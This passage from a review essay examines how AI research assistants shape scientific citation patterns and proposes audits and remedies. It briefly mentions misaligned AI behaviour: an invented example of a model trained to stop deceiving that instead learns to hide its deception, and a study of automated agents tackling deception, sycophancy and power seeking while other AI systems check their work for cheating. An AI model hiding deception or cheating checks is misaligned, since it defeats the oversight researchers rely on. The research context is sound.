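About half of each gap in 2023–24 therefore existed before language models were in wide use. Only comparing the references in AI-assisted papers with those in other papers from those years could attribute about twice as much of the difference to AI as it could have caused.

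This problem affects the event study by Kusumegi and colleagues much less. If an adopter's references have a median age of seven years both before and after adoption, and a non-adopter's stay at eight, the one-year gap cancels out. Earlier habits could produce the 0.379-year shift only if adopters were already moving towards newer work faster than other authors. Chen and colleagues combine all the years before 2023 into one period, so their results cannot show whether that was happening.

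Their results do show that the gap grew. The difference in median reference age was 0.64 years larger in 2023–24 than before 2023. That is more than the 0.379-year shift among adopters, perhaps partly because the comparison leaves out authors whose scores changed sign between the two periods. Most of the growth came from the less resistant group, whose mean reference age fell from 9.75 years before 2023 to 9.01 in 2025–26. The resistant group's mean rose only slightly, from 10.50 to 10.60. Reference lists had generally been getting older for decades, so a fall of this size among frequent users of AI writing would be a marked change.

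But the growth of the gap is not necessarily an effect of AI either. Chen and colleagues grouped authors by how they wrote after 2023. An author who changed subject in 2023, and so changed vocabulary and references, could land in the less resistant group for that reason. The researchers adjusted for broad fields, but many changes of subject happen within a single field.

Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern over time in the range of subjects scientists publish on. In data on 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine, they matched those whose recent papers showed strong signs of AI writing with those whose papers showed almost none. The first group was already publishing in more fields before 2023, and the difference then widened. The researchers think this reflects both who took up AI and what happened afterwards, but they cannot say how much of the widening AI caused.

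### Longer and more varied reference lists

AI-assisted papers also tend to cite more works, on a wider range of topics, as Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*. They analysed 69,209 papers in health informatics, the study of health data and computing. They used a classifier trained on original abstracts and AI rewrites to divide papers published since ChatGPT's release into AI-assisted and independent ones.

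One of their measures, Rao-Stirling diversity, is the average distance between the topics of two references drawn at random from a paper's reference list. A list split between cardiology and computer vision scores much higher than one split between cardiology and heart surgery. Making a list longer doesn't by itself raise the score much, so the extra diversity probably isn't just a result of length.

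The AI-assisted papers drew on a wider literature than the others but covered fewer topics, and their titles and abstracts were closer to the typical wording for those topics. Feng and colleagues warn that some of the extra references may be only loosely connected to the argument. They did not check whether the citations supported the text.

They also compared groups of papers instead of following the same authors over time. Authors with signs of AI writing already drew on more subfields before 2023, so part of the extra diversity may have come from differences between the authors. References have also become more varied overall. Zheng and colleagues found that 37.4% of references in 2025 were to work outside the citing paper's field, 6.1% higher than expected from the earlier trend.

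A study that followed authors gives more reason for caution. Yan and Ni (2026), in *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge*, compared papers by the same author in the same field, using about two million articles from 2021 to 2024. They measured breadth as entropy:

H = −Σ p_f ln(p_f)

Here p_f is the share of references that go to field f. If all the references go to one field, H = 0, and if they divide evenly among four fields, H = 1.39. The estimated difference in H between a text with no AI-like features and one made up entirely of them fell from 1.28 in 2021 to 0.46 in 2024.

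Papers with more AI-like text already had broader references in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A more likely explanation than ChatGPT is that researchers write in a more standardised style when they address several fields, and the detector picks up that style. The link later weakened, but papers with more AI-like text still had broader references in 2024, so the change does not mean that AI narrowed anyone's reading. As more people used AI for every kind of paper, AI-like wording may have become a weaker sign of interdisciplinary work.

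### AI as a research method

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) is a prominent study that appears to show AI narrowing science. It examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 and identified those that used AI as a research method, such as a neural network that predicts the shape of a protein. If a biologist asked a chatbot for papers about proteins and then did an ordinary experiment, the resulting paper would not count as using AI. Much of the period also predates language models, and the researchers call their results for the years since 2023 preliminary.

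When each paper was represented as an embedding, papers that used AI covered a space 4.63% smaller in diameter than an equal sample of papers that didn't. A topic's popularity and funding hardly explained whether scientists used AI to study it, but the availability of data did, which suggests that they use AI where there is plenty of data to train it on.

The result comes from comparing papers that used AI, only 0.75% of the total, with papers that didn't. Adding a narrow group of papers to a broad one doesn't make the total narrower. Science as a whole would narrow only if AI projects replaced work on other topics, which this comparison doesn't measure.

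Hao and colleagues also found that citations were more concentrated among AI papers than among other papers, with Gini coefficients of 0.754 and 0.690. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited each other 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. These results show that attention gathers around a few AI papers, but not whether scientists found those papers with an AI research assistant.

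### Why models and published papers disagree

When Liu and colleagues had models replace authors' citations from memory, the models chose older papers than the authors had, and in some cases papers with over four times as many citations. Kusumegi and colleagues found that the references of researchers who adopted AI became newer and slightly less cited, though both results could be right.

This may be partly because people who use AI often search with it, and a search can return papers that a model would not produce from its training alone. The Bing records support this, because Bing Chat could search the web and its launch coincided with a shift towards newer and less cited papers. The audit of Asta also supports it, because most of Asta's references had 100 citations or fewer. But this evidence is indirect, and when Liu's team gave a model live search, they did not report how it changed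 the age or citation counts of the papers the model chose.

Authors may also reject many of a model's suggestions, or rarely ask for any. If a tenth of an author's references came from a model whose choices had four times as many citations as the author's own, the average of log citations would rise by about 0.1 × ln 4 = 0.14, or 15%. If only one reference in a hundred came from the model, the rise would be 1.4%, and a small shift towards newer papers could hide it. The observed change of −2.34% therefore suggests that adopters took few references from such models, or that other changes outweighed the effect of those references. Nobody has tested this directly by comparing what an assistant suggested with what authors kept. Alemohammad and colleagues found that models share strong preferences among papers, but say that their experiment does not measure what authors do with a draft.

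An average can also hide growing attention to a few famous papers. Suppose an author used to cite ten papers with 100 citations each, and now cites nine with 60 and one with 5,000. The average of log(citations + 1) falls by the equivalent of about 6%, even though the author now cites a famous paper. If thousands of authors add the same famous paper, citations become more concentrated while the typical reference becomes less cited. Kusumegi and colleagues could check for this by measuring how much adopters' reference lists overlap and what share of their citations goes to the top 1% of papers.

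Later work by Zhao and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, gives some reason to suspect such a pattern. In papers that also contained untraceable references, the real references tended to go to more productive and more cited authors. This is consistent with the earlier result, because a famous scientist's latest paper is both new and little cited. But authors who fail to notice invented references probably check less carefully than most, so their lists may be closer to what a model would produce by itself.

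The tools have changed too. Zhao and colleagues found that invented references rose most steeply from mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and suggest that AI search and research agents began to supply citations then. The data used by Kusumegi and colleagues end in June 2024, so they may mostly describe people who used chatbots to improve their writing. The newer tools do not seem to have reversed the shift in the age of references, since the gap that Chen and colleagues measured was slightly larger in 2025–26 than in 2023–24. But Chen and colleagues did not measure how highly cited the references were, so it is unclear whether users of the newer tools still cite lesser-known work.

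## How small biases could compound over repeated use

An AI research assistant's slight preference for highly cited papers could grow stronger with use. If the assistant shows a user a well-known paper and the user cites it, the extra citation raises the paper's position in tools that rank by citation count. The user's article may also become training data for the next language model. Either change makes assistants more likely to show the same paper to the next user. Nobody seems to have tracked a paper through this whole loop, but researchers have studied most of the steps separately.

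### Which steps researchers have measured

There is good evidence that when people read lists, such as the weekly email to economists, being more visible brings a paper more citations. The same effect is expected with AI assistants but has not yet been shown. Al Kalbani and colleagues think that access to papers may come to influence citation rates as more authors cite what AI tools give them, but they did not test this.

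Invented references in papers show that authors copy at least some of a model's suggestions, and later checks remove few of these references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of the invented references in arXiv submissions got past the site's moderators. They also checked the journal versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had untraceable references, and found that 85% of the invented references remained. A growing number of invented references have their own entries in Google Scholar, where other authors can find them. Real papers that a model suggests should survive these checks at least as well.

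Tools that add a citation bonus are designed to rank papers higher when they have more citations. A few more citations probably move a paper up only slightly, though the size of the effect is unknown.

Citations seem only weakly linked to how well a model remembers an ordinary paper. Among the real papers that GPT-4.1 named, Niimi found a correlation of 0.75 between the logarithm of a paper's citations and the accuracy of the model's record, but the median paper had 818 citations. *LLM-Metrics* (Shen, Zhao and Zhu, 2026) tested 17 models with multiple-choice questions about 549 computer science papers, which had a median of 24 citations, and found a correlation of only 0.15 between a paper's citations and the models' memory of it. The questions were also imperfect, since the example question about a paper's title already contains the title. Neither study shows that citations make models remember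 papers better, because online discussion of a paper could both bring it citations and put it in the training text. If citations do help, this part of the loop would mainly benefit papers that are already famous.

Simulations of recommender systems, such as those in online shops, feed users' choices back into later recommendations. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) found that this feedback amplified popularity bias. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used Amazon data and periodically retrained the recommender. Individual customers bought a wider range of products, but customers as a group concentrated on fewer. The same could happen to researchers who use AI assistants, but these results depend on the simulations' assumptions about how shoppers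 respond to recommendations.

### A model with two papers

A simple model can show how the loop might work. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a forecast. Two papers are equally good and answer the same questions, but one has 100 citations and the other has 10. People who search without an assistant cite the papers in proportion to their citations, much as in Price's model. The assistant cites them in proportion to their citations raised to a power b, and a share s of all references comes through the assistant. The less-cited paper then receives this share of new citations:

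w = (1 − s) × y / (x + y) + s × y^b / (x^b + y^b)

Here x and y are the citation counts of the more-cited and less-cited papers. Suppose x = 100, y = 10, b = 1.3 and s = 0.5. People give the less-cited paper 10/110, or 9.1%, of their citations. The assistant gives it 4.8%, because 100^1.3 is about 398 and 10^1.3 is about 20. The average of the two shares is 6.9%.

Suppose 100 new citations arrive in each round, and both people and the assistant use the updated totals. The table shows the less-cited paper's share of new citations for three values of b, with s fixed at 0.5.

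| Round | b = 0.7 | b = 1 | b = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9% | 9.1% | 6.9% |
| 2 | 14.8% | 9.1% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 16.1% | 9.1% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 17.8% | 9.1% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 20.3% | 9.1% | 4.0% |

After ten rounds, the less-cited paper has about 60 citations if b is 1.3, 101 if b is 1, and 186 if b is 0.7. An assistant with b below 1 still cites the famous paper more often, but less often than people do, so the gap narrows.

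In this model, b determines whether the gap widens or narrows, and s determines how fast. If b is above 1, the less-cited paper's share falls towards zero even when few people use the assistant. But people continue to cite it in proportion to its existing citations, which slows the fall. For its share of all citations to halve, the total must grow by a factor of at least 2^(1/s). That is a factor of four if s = 0.5. If only a tenth of references came through assistants (s = 0.1), the factor would be about 1,000, and the loop would be too slow to matter for most papers.

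No published study seems to have estimated b for an AI research assistant. Researchers could do so by taking papers that are equally relevant to a set of questions. They could then plot how often the assistant cites each paper against the paper's citation count, with both on logarithmic scales, and b would be the slope.

### Would a few papers win everything?

*Connectivity of Growing Random Networks*, by Krapivsky, Redner and Leyvraz, models a literature in which papers arrive one at a time and each cites one earlier paper. The probability of citing a paper is proportional to its number of links (its citations plus its own single reference) raised to a power. If the power is exactly 1, citations follow a heavy-tailed distribution like Price's. If it is below 1, very high citation counts are much rarer. If it is above 1, almost every new paper eventually cites the same one. With a power of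 1.3, for example, the number of papers with more than three citations stops growing, however many new papers arrive.

Real literatures may be too small for a single winner to stand out. *Scale-free networks as preasymptotic regimes of superlinear preferential attachment* (Krapivsky and Krioukov, 2008) calculates how large a network must be before this happens, using the share of papers cited exactly once, which should fall almost to zero as the network grows. With a power of 1.15 and two references per paper, the share would still be about 12% after 10 billion papers, and reaching 1% would take roughly 10^17. With a power of 1.3, reaching 1% would take about 1.2 billion papers, several times as many as the indexes behind current assistants contain. Longer reference lists would increase the number of papers needed.

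When people choose what to cite, a paper's citation rate may already grow slightly faster than in proportion to the citations it has. In *The transition towards immortality*, Golosovsky and Solomon (2013) followed 40,195 physics papers from 1984 and found that the citation rate grew as a power of existing citations, with the exponent rising from 1 (proportional growth) for young papers to 1.28 for old ones. Most of the papers attracted citations for six to ten years, but those with more than about 600 were still gaining them at an increasing rate after 25 years. A different method put the exponent close to 1 in the same data, though Golosovsky and Solomon found its results inconsistent with one another. Redner, in *Citation Statistics From More Than a Century of Physical Review*, also found growth consistent with an exponent of 1.

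Physicists' citations have not converged on a single paper, so a power of 1.3 in an assistant need not produce that result either. One reason is that papers tend to be cited less as they age, which the model by Krapivsky and colleagues leaves out.

### The same fear about web search

Twenty years ago, researchers worried about a similar loop on the web. Search engines ranked pages partly by the number of links to them, users clicked on the top results, and some of those users created new links to the same pages. In *The egalitarian effect of search engines* (2006), Fortunato, Menczer and colleagues calculated how strong this effect should be. A page's position improved with the number of links to it raised to the power of 1.1, and clicks fell with position raised to the power of 1.63. Traffic should therefore have grown with the number of links raised to the power of 1.1 × 1.63, or about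 1.8.

In a study of 28,164 web pages, a page with twice as many links typically got less than twice the traffic. The proposed explanation is that most queries are specific, so a page that ranks millionth on the whole web can come first for a query that only 20 pages match. A simulation with realistic numbers of matching pages reproduced the observed traffic. But the traffic data included visits that did not come from search engines, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search.

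Specific research questions could protect lesser-known papers in the same way. A question about naps and memory in people over 60 should exclude most of the famous papers on sleep. But a search by meaning has no natural cut-off. If a tool keeps a large pool of loosely related papers and then adds a citation bonus, famous general papers could still outrank more specific ones. An assistant's b may therefore depend on how strictly it filters for relevance before considering citations.

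### When models also write the papers

As more authors write with AI, papers by people will increasingly compete for citations with papers by models. Alemohammad and colleagues simulated this by repeating their experiment with random panels of 30 papers and a limit of ten citations, starting with the same 120 real papers. In each round, a model wrote 120 short reviews and position pieces, which joined the pool for the next round. After eleven rounds, the pool held 1,440 papers, of which one in twelve was real. The researchers ran the simulation separately for eight models from OpenAI and Google, but left out the Claude models, which could not keep to the citation limit in repeated rounds.

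The real papers' share of citations fell from 100% to 15.6%. By then they filled only about 8% of the places in the panels, so their share was still almost twice what random choice would give. The models also became more likely to cite a real paper when it appeared. On average, they cited it in 33% of its appearances at the start and 63% at the end, while the rate for model-written papers stayed between 27% and 34%.

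A fixed preference for real papers can produce this rise. When all 30 papers in a panel are real, they compete with each other for ten citations, but when only two are real, nearly all the others are papers the model is less likely to choose. To test this explanation, the researchers compared how often a model cited the same real paper in different panels from the same round. For the model with the strongest effect, each additional real paper in the panel lowered that paper's chance of being cited by about three percentage points. Random choice showed no such effect.

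Competition may not explain the whole rise. In the first round with model-written papers, when half the pool was real, the models cited both kinds about equally often. In the final round, they cited papers from the first generation 40% of the times they appeared, compared with about 28% for papers from the fourth generation onwards. If the later papers were less useful, the real ones would have gained citations for that reason too.

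Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that repeated use neither weakened nor strengthened the models' preference. In every round, every model's citations remained more concentrated than expected by chance. In the last round, the most cited tenth of papers received between 31% and 40% of citations, compared with 29% expected by chance. But the researchers did not retrain the models, which handled each task as a separate request with no memory of earlier ones, so little could have changed the preference.

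The experiment included only part of a feedback loop, because the researchers always chose the panels at random. A paper that received many citations in one round was no more likely to appear in the next. Earlier papers influenced later ones only through their content, since the models wrote each new paper after reading a panel of older ones. To create a full loop, the researchers would have to show highly cited papers more often or train new models on the papers from earlier rounds.

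The wording of model-written text may also give it an advantage. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) gave models two abstracts of the same paper, one by its human authors and one by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and asked which to include in a literature review. GPT-4 chose its own abstract 77% of the time. Human research assistants also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, by 167 choices to 88, so these may simply have been clearer. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed a later version of the experiment with five models. The models chose model-written abstracts about 61% of the time and showed no detectable extra preference for their own.

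These results are compatible with the higher citation rate of real papers in the repeated rounds. Laurito and colleagues compared two descriptions of the same research, whereas the real and model-written papers in the other experiment differed in content. An author who has a model write the abstract might therefore gain some exposure, but the advantage would disappear once most authors did the same.

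### When assistants share a preference

If different assistants favoured different papers, their biases would partly cancel out. Suppose that in the two-paper model a quarter of references come through an assistant with b = 1.3 and another quarter through one with b = 0.7. The less-cited paper would receive 9.9% of new citations, close to the 9.1% it would get without any assistant. If both assistants had b = 1.3, it would receive 6.9%, the same as if one such assistant supplied half of all references.

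Current models seem closer to the case of two similar assistants. Alemohammad and colleagues calculated that dividing tasks evenly among eleven models from three companies would remove only 28% of the extra overlap between reference lists. The relevant value of s could therefore be the combined share of all assistants, even if no single product dominates. But the calculation covers only the final choice among papers in a panel. Complete tools also differ in their indexes and ranking rules, so they may agree less than the models inside them do.

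### What could break the loop

The loop is weaker for new topics. When researchers begin to study a new method or disease, few papers on it have many citations, so a citation bonus has little effect on rankings, and models may have learned nothing about the subject in training. An assistant could still steer users towards famous papers from a neighbouring field.

Human reading also slows the loop, since researchers still find papers through colleagues, talks and journals. How much it slows the loop depends on s, which nobody has measured. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 75 of 86 researchers used AI tools for research, but we can't tell from this what share of their references came from those tools. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* found that researchers who adopted language models cited slightly less-cited work than before. This is some evidence against a strong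 loop up to mid-2024, though many of those researchers may have used AI only for writing.

Retraining could reduce a model's preference for older papers, because the new model learns about recent papers that its predecessor could not have known. But it could also reinforce earlier models' biases, because the training text may contain references those models suggested. Zhao and colleagues warn that models could learn invented references in this way, though they did not measure this. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) found that, in simulated recommender systems, training on data shaped by earlier recommendations made users' behaviour increasingly alike with each cycle.

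A rise in concentration would not be enough to show that such a loop exists. In *Science Utopia?*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a research system in which over 40,000 AI agents acted as scientists, publishing papers, citing earlier ones and competing for grants. Resources became concentrated over time, yet agents who narrowly won early funding had no significant career advantage in the next three years. Researchers could use a simulation like this to compare how a literature develops when the agents' search tool ranks papers partly by citations and when it does not, keeping everything else the same.

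## What this could mean for AI alignment research

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Much of it appears outside journals and conferences, and a few companies write many of its most cited papers. The biases of AI research assistants could therefore matter more here than in most fields. But nobody seems to have published an audit of how these tools handle alignment literature, so this concern is mostly inferred from other subjects.

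### Where alignment research appears

The Alignment Journal, which began inviting submissions in 2026, describes alignment research as "scattered across multiple venues". Researchers post papers on arXiv and present them at machine learning conferences. They also write for the discussion site LessWrong and for the Alignment Forum, a related site for alignment research. AI companies report results on their own blogs and in system cards, which describe a new model and its safety tests.

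Kirchner and colleagues (2022) collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 alignment papers from arXiv for *Researching Alignment Research*. Theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv. *Unintentional AI safety research*, a LessWrong post, cites a 2022 survey in which about half of respondents called the Alignment Forum their primary platform for sharing research. The balance has probably moved towards arXiv and conferences since then, but there seems to be no newer count that includes forum posts.

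Even people who study alignment research have trouble collecting its literature. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares papers on AI safety, which includes alignment, with papers on AI ethics, which covers subjects such as fairness and accountability. The ethics papers came from two conferences. No peer-reviewed conference covers only AI safety, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added papers from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers to an existing collection.

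### Who gets cited, and who works together

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five AI companies with six leading US universities, using papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the universities. Across all generative AI papers, the companies averaged 78 citations per paper and the universities 22.

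Some of this lead may be deserved. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds a similar advantage for industry-funded AI research in general and attributes part of it to the software, datasets and models that companies supply. But people also use citation counts to decide which papers define the field. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) begins its analysis with four "canonical" papers, chosen based on expert judgement and on each having over 1,000 citations. All four came wholly or partly from OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic.

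Safety and ethics researchers mostly work separately. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship in 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. They found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one of the two communities, and 5% of papers accounted for over 85% of the links between them. However, about half of the authors in the network had published on both subjects, so researchers are less divided than these figures suggest.

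Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model rate how far each paper engaged with the other field, and classed 95.4% of them as disengaged. Many technical papers have no particular reason to discuss the other field, so a high figure is unsurprising. Neither study traced citations, and it remains unclear how often safety papers cite ethics papers or how often researchers outside the large companies cite one another.

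### Posts that scholarly indexes miss

Some alignment research is missing from the catalogues that assistants search. Strauss and colleagues found that OpenAlex, one of the main sources for the Consensus index, omits papers published only on company websites and has no papers listed under Anthropic. They had to collect Anthropic's and OpenAI's research from the companies' sites, and they left out system cards. OpenAlex includes most arXiv papers, so an assistant can probably find company research that is also on arXiv.

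Coverage of forum posts is patchy too. A commenter on *Google Scholar is now listing some EA Forum posts*, a discussion on a forum whose readers overlap with LessWrong's, could not tell which posts Google Scholar included or why some had the wrong titles. Authors can solve this by turning a post into an arXiv paper, but arXiv has made that harder for some kinds of writing. In *Attention Authors* (2025), it announced that its computer science section would accept review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Some conceptual alignment work probably falls into these categories.

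A paper in the index can still have the wrong citation count. OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback had about 13,000 citations, but the data that Strauss and colleagues used included only an earlier version, under another title and with no citations. Some papers on Transformer Circuits, a website for interpretability research, also have copies on arXiv. A former member of the team behind the site admitted, in a comment on the LessWrong post *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, to overlooking arXiv copies because they had almost no citations. A tool that ranks by citations could also miss these copies if readers mostly cite the web versions.

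We can fairly safely infer that assistants limited to scholarly catalogues will miss many forum posts. Chatbots and deep research agents that search the open web can reach these posts, but nobody seems to have measured how often they cite them.

### New work in a growing field

According to ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, AI safety research grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022. That is about 33% a year. In a field that keeps growing at this rate, about a quarter of everything ever published is less than a year old:

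1 − 1/1.33 ≈ 0.25

A model whose training data ended a year ago would know none of that quarter unless it searched. This is an estimate from an old growth rate, not a measurement of any model. Even so, citing from memory is probably especially risky in such a young field.

A tool that searches can find this new work, but how high it ranks the work depends on its bonuses for citations and recency. A citation bonus may help alignment papers when they compete with other AI papers, since ETO found that safety papers had been cited 33 times on average, compared with 16 for AI papers overall. But a few famous papers probably raise that average a lot, and the bonus would not help a new or obscure paper.

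If assistants favour highly cited alignment research, they will probably also favour the subjects large companies study. Strauss and colleagues found that the companies' citation lead came mainly from work on aligning and testing models before release, while universities led in research on ethics and bias. A newcomer who relied on such an assistant could get a good introduction to training methods but hear little about what happens after people start using a model.

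### Claims without their critics

In alignment research, a critical reply can matter as much as the claim it answers. Suppose a company reports that a training method stops a model from deceiving users, and its paper is cited 800 times. A forum post then shows that the model has only learned to hide its deception better. A researcher who finds the paper but not the post might build on a method that makes the problem worse.

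This example is invented, but there is evidence that language models neglect criticism. Liu and colleagues studied papers on language processing, a neighbouring field, and found that models criticised other work less often than the papers' authors had. Venkit and colleagues found in *DeepTRACE* that deep research agents gave highly one-sided answers to debatable questions. Neither study tested whether a tool that cites an alignment claim also cites its best-known rebuttal.

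Critics on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum often write comments instead of separate posts, which adds to the problem. The Alignment Research Dataset was made specifically for this literature, but one of its maintainers wrote under the LessWrong post that it did not collect comments.

The Alignment Journal may make some criticism easier to find. It invites negative results, failed attempts at formalisation and refutations of published results, and it requires most submissions to be on arXiv or a similar site. It plans to publish a reviewer's summary of strengths and caveats with each paper, but an assistant that indexes only the authors' abstract would miss those caveats.

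### The one direct measurement

Jinadu and colleagues tested authority cues across 25 computer science topics, including "LLM Alignment". Swapping the cues of prominent and obscure papers changed 27.3% of the models' recommendations on alignment, compared with 39.2% across all topics. Only attention mechanisms, a component of language models, had a lower rate (15.7%), while text summarisation had the highest (57.8%).

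Giving papers of middling standing more impressive cues changed 21.9% of alignment recommendations, almost the same as the 21.7% across all topics. The swap changed 5.4 more recommendations per 100 than this boost did for alignment, compared with 17.5 more across all topics. If the boost roughly shows how many recommendations would change anyway, models relied less on prestige for alignment papers than for most others.

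This is mildly reassuring, but the result covers only ten alignment questions, put to eight models with three prompts. Treating the roughly 240 comparisons as independent gives a 95% margin of error of almost six percentage points, and the real margin is probably larger because answers to the same question are not independent. The candidates were also papers from Semantic Scholar, and arXiv preprints were at the bottom of the venue prestige scale, so the test cannot show what a model would do with a forum post or whether a search would have found it.

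### When an AI system does the research

AI systems now do some alignment research themselves, including searching for earlier work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Anthropic also published the study on its Alignment Science Blog.

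Each run began with four "librarian" agents. They searched the web, read papers and wrote a shared survey of methods, with instructions for reproducing each one. Five researcher agents then read the survey and spent up to 48 hours proposing methods, training a small model and comparing scores. They could also search the web and add to the survey. One addition drew on two arXiv papers and a company blog post, so these agents were not limited to conventional papers.

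The agents mostly settled on one well-known approach to each problem. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an idea that builds on a 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Chen, Wen and Kirchner say the agents converged on these approaches because of the dominant literature.

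The literature may be only part of the explanation. The agents could see one another's code and scores, so they may have copied whatever worked. They also had only about 30 minutes of training time per method and could not use a stronger model as a teacher, which ruled out many alternatives. On two of the ten problems, they switched to a different type of training when it performed better. Comparing the variety of methods in repeated runs with and without the survey would help show how much the literature contributed.

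Experienced researchers did not propose more original ideas than the agents. A language model judge rated the novelty of the agents' winning methods at 39 for sycophancy and 42 for power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for human ideas. When the researchers accepted only methods that the judge rated as novel, the winners' scores rose to 64 and 66. In separate behavioural tests, the more novel method did much better than the usual one for power seeking but worse for sycophancy. Across the ten problems, runs that explored a wider range of methods did not score higher.

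Relying on familiar work therefore did not clearly harm the agents' results on these tasks. But these tasks had established benchmarks, on which a poor method soon gets a low score. The agents would get no such warning about a problem that nobody had learned to measure. If the only description of that problem were in an obscure forum post, a librarian agent that missed the post could leave all five researcher agents unaware of the problem. This is an inference, since the experiment did not test the effect of removing individual sources from the survey.

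Some evidence suggests that the initial literature review matters. In tests on sycophancy, agents achieved 29.4% of the possible improvement with the review and 20.7% without it, while removing internet access had no detectable effect. The papers found at the start may therefore matter more than those the agents look up later. But each condition had only one run, so the difference could be due to chance.

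A human researcher who uses an assistant may notice that it has left out an important paper. That safeguard is weaker here. The agents produced 1,601 methods, each with a short write-up that had to cite at least five works, or at least 8,000 citations in total. Other AI systems checked the write-ups against the code and looked for cheating. People can read the write-ups, but it seems unlikely that anyone would check them all for missing papers.

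The agents' choices could eventually affect models that people use. In an early trial, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated alignment test, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

### How assistants could help

AI tools may also help alignment researchers find work they would otherwise miss. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database built by a newcomer to the field who had trouble finding relevant datasets, many of which were in little-known papers. The author started with about 350 papers, collected roughly 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and had Claude read and label those it confidently judged to be about AI safety. The database grew to nearly 4,000 papers, and the author used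 it to find datasets for another project.

This method can find papers that nobody has cited, but it depends on the starting list and, as the author acknowledges, under-represents blog posts. The example also lacks a comparison with what the same person would have found through Google Scholar or colleagues. The example does show that a newcomer can use AI to find obscure alignment work, but an ordinary assistant may not produce the same result.

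Assistants might also connect safety research with ethics research. Roytburg and Miller point out that safety researchers who study interpretability and ethics researchers who study transparency both try to explain how opaque models work. A search by meaning could match papers from the two groups even though they use different terms. Liu and colleagues found that models rarely cite an author's collaborators, which could also help researchers find outside work in a field where most people work within one community. Nobody seems to have tested either possibility on alignment papers.

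### A feasible audit

A small audit could replace much of this inference with measurements. It might use thirty questions: ten on subjects researchers mainly write about in papers, ten on subjects they mainly discuss on forums and company blogs, and ten on prominent claims that have received serious critical replies.

For each question, three experts would independently list up to 15 works that a newcomer should read, including forum posts, comments and system cards. At two hours per list, this would take 180 hours. It would cost $27,000 at the $150 an hour that Chen, Wen and Kirchner paid their human researchers.

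The auditors would then put every question to five tools, five times each, for 750 answers. The tools could include a specialised assistant, two deep research agents, and a general chatbot with and without search. Experts would also judge suggestions not on their lists, without knowing which tool made them, because a tool may find good work that the experts overlooked.

The main result would be the share of listed works that each tool found, broken down by venue, age and type of author. For the ten disputed claims, the auditors would count how often an answer that cited one of them also cited the reply to it. They could search for each missed work by its exact title to see whether the tool could find it at all. If it could, the problem would be in the query, the ranking or the final choice of references.

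Thirty questions would be enough to detect a large bias but not a small one. Suppose the tools find 60% of the listed papers and 40% of the listed forum posts, and this gap of 20 percentage points varies between questions with a standard deviation of 35 points. The standard error would be 35/√30, or 6.4 points, giving a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 33 points. Repeating each question would help only a little if most of the variation was between questions.

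Such a gap could also arise because the forum posts were less useful. The experts should therefore rate each work's importance, so that the auditors can compare papers and posts with similar ratings. Another test could label the same text once as a conference paper and once as an Alignment Forum post, to see whether the label alone changes a model's choice.

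## Designs that could correct the bias

Designers who find that an assistant favours famous papers can change the model's instructions, the information it reads, the ranking, the index or what the user sees. Researchers have tested several of these remedies, though often outside scholarly search. Nobody seems to have changed a working assistant and then measured what its users cited.

| Remedy | Where researchers have tested it |
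|---|---|
| Telling the model to ignore prestige | Models choosing one of ten computer science papers |
| Hiding metadata | Models citing up to ten of 30 papers |
| Mixing models | A calculation from the same citations |
| Comparing papers of the same age | Citation records in physics |
| Penalising similar results | Searches of COVID-19 papers |
| Sharing exposure between groups of authors | Past queries from Semantic Scholar |
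| Reserving random places | A website of jokes and simulated web searches |
| Adding library access | Two AI agents searching for one phrase |
| Showing the candidates | A paper-search tool, tested for accuracy but not bias |
| Publishing exposure counts, showing critical citations | Apparently nowhere |

### Telling the model to ignore prestige

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. Jinadu and colleagues tried two versions when they swapped authority cues between prominent and obscure papers. In the mild version, they told models to judge technical contribution, method and relevance, and to disregard fame, institution, h-index and citation counts. In the strong version, they told models to ignore all prestige signals, including venue, and judge only the abstract.

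| Prompt | Choices changed by swap | Explanations mentioning standing or newness |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 44.2% | 31.6% |
| Mild | 41.9% | 13.4% |
| Strong | 31.4% | 7.6% |

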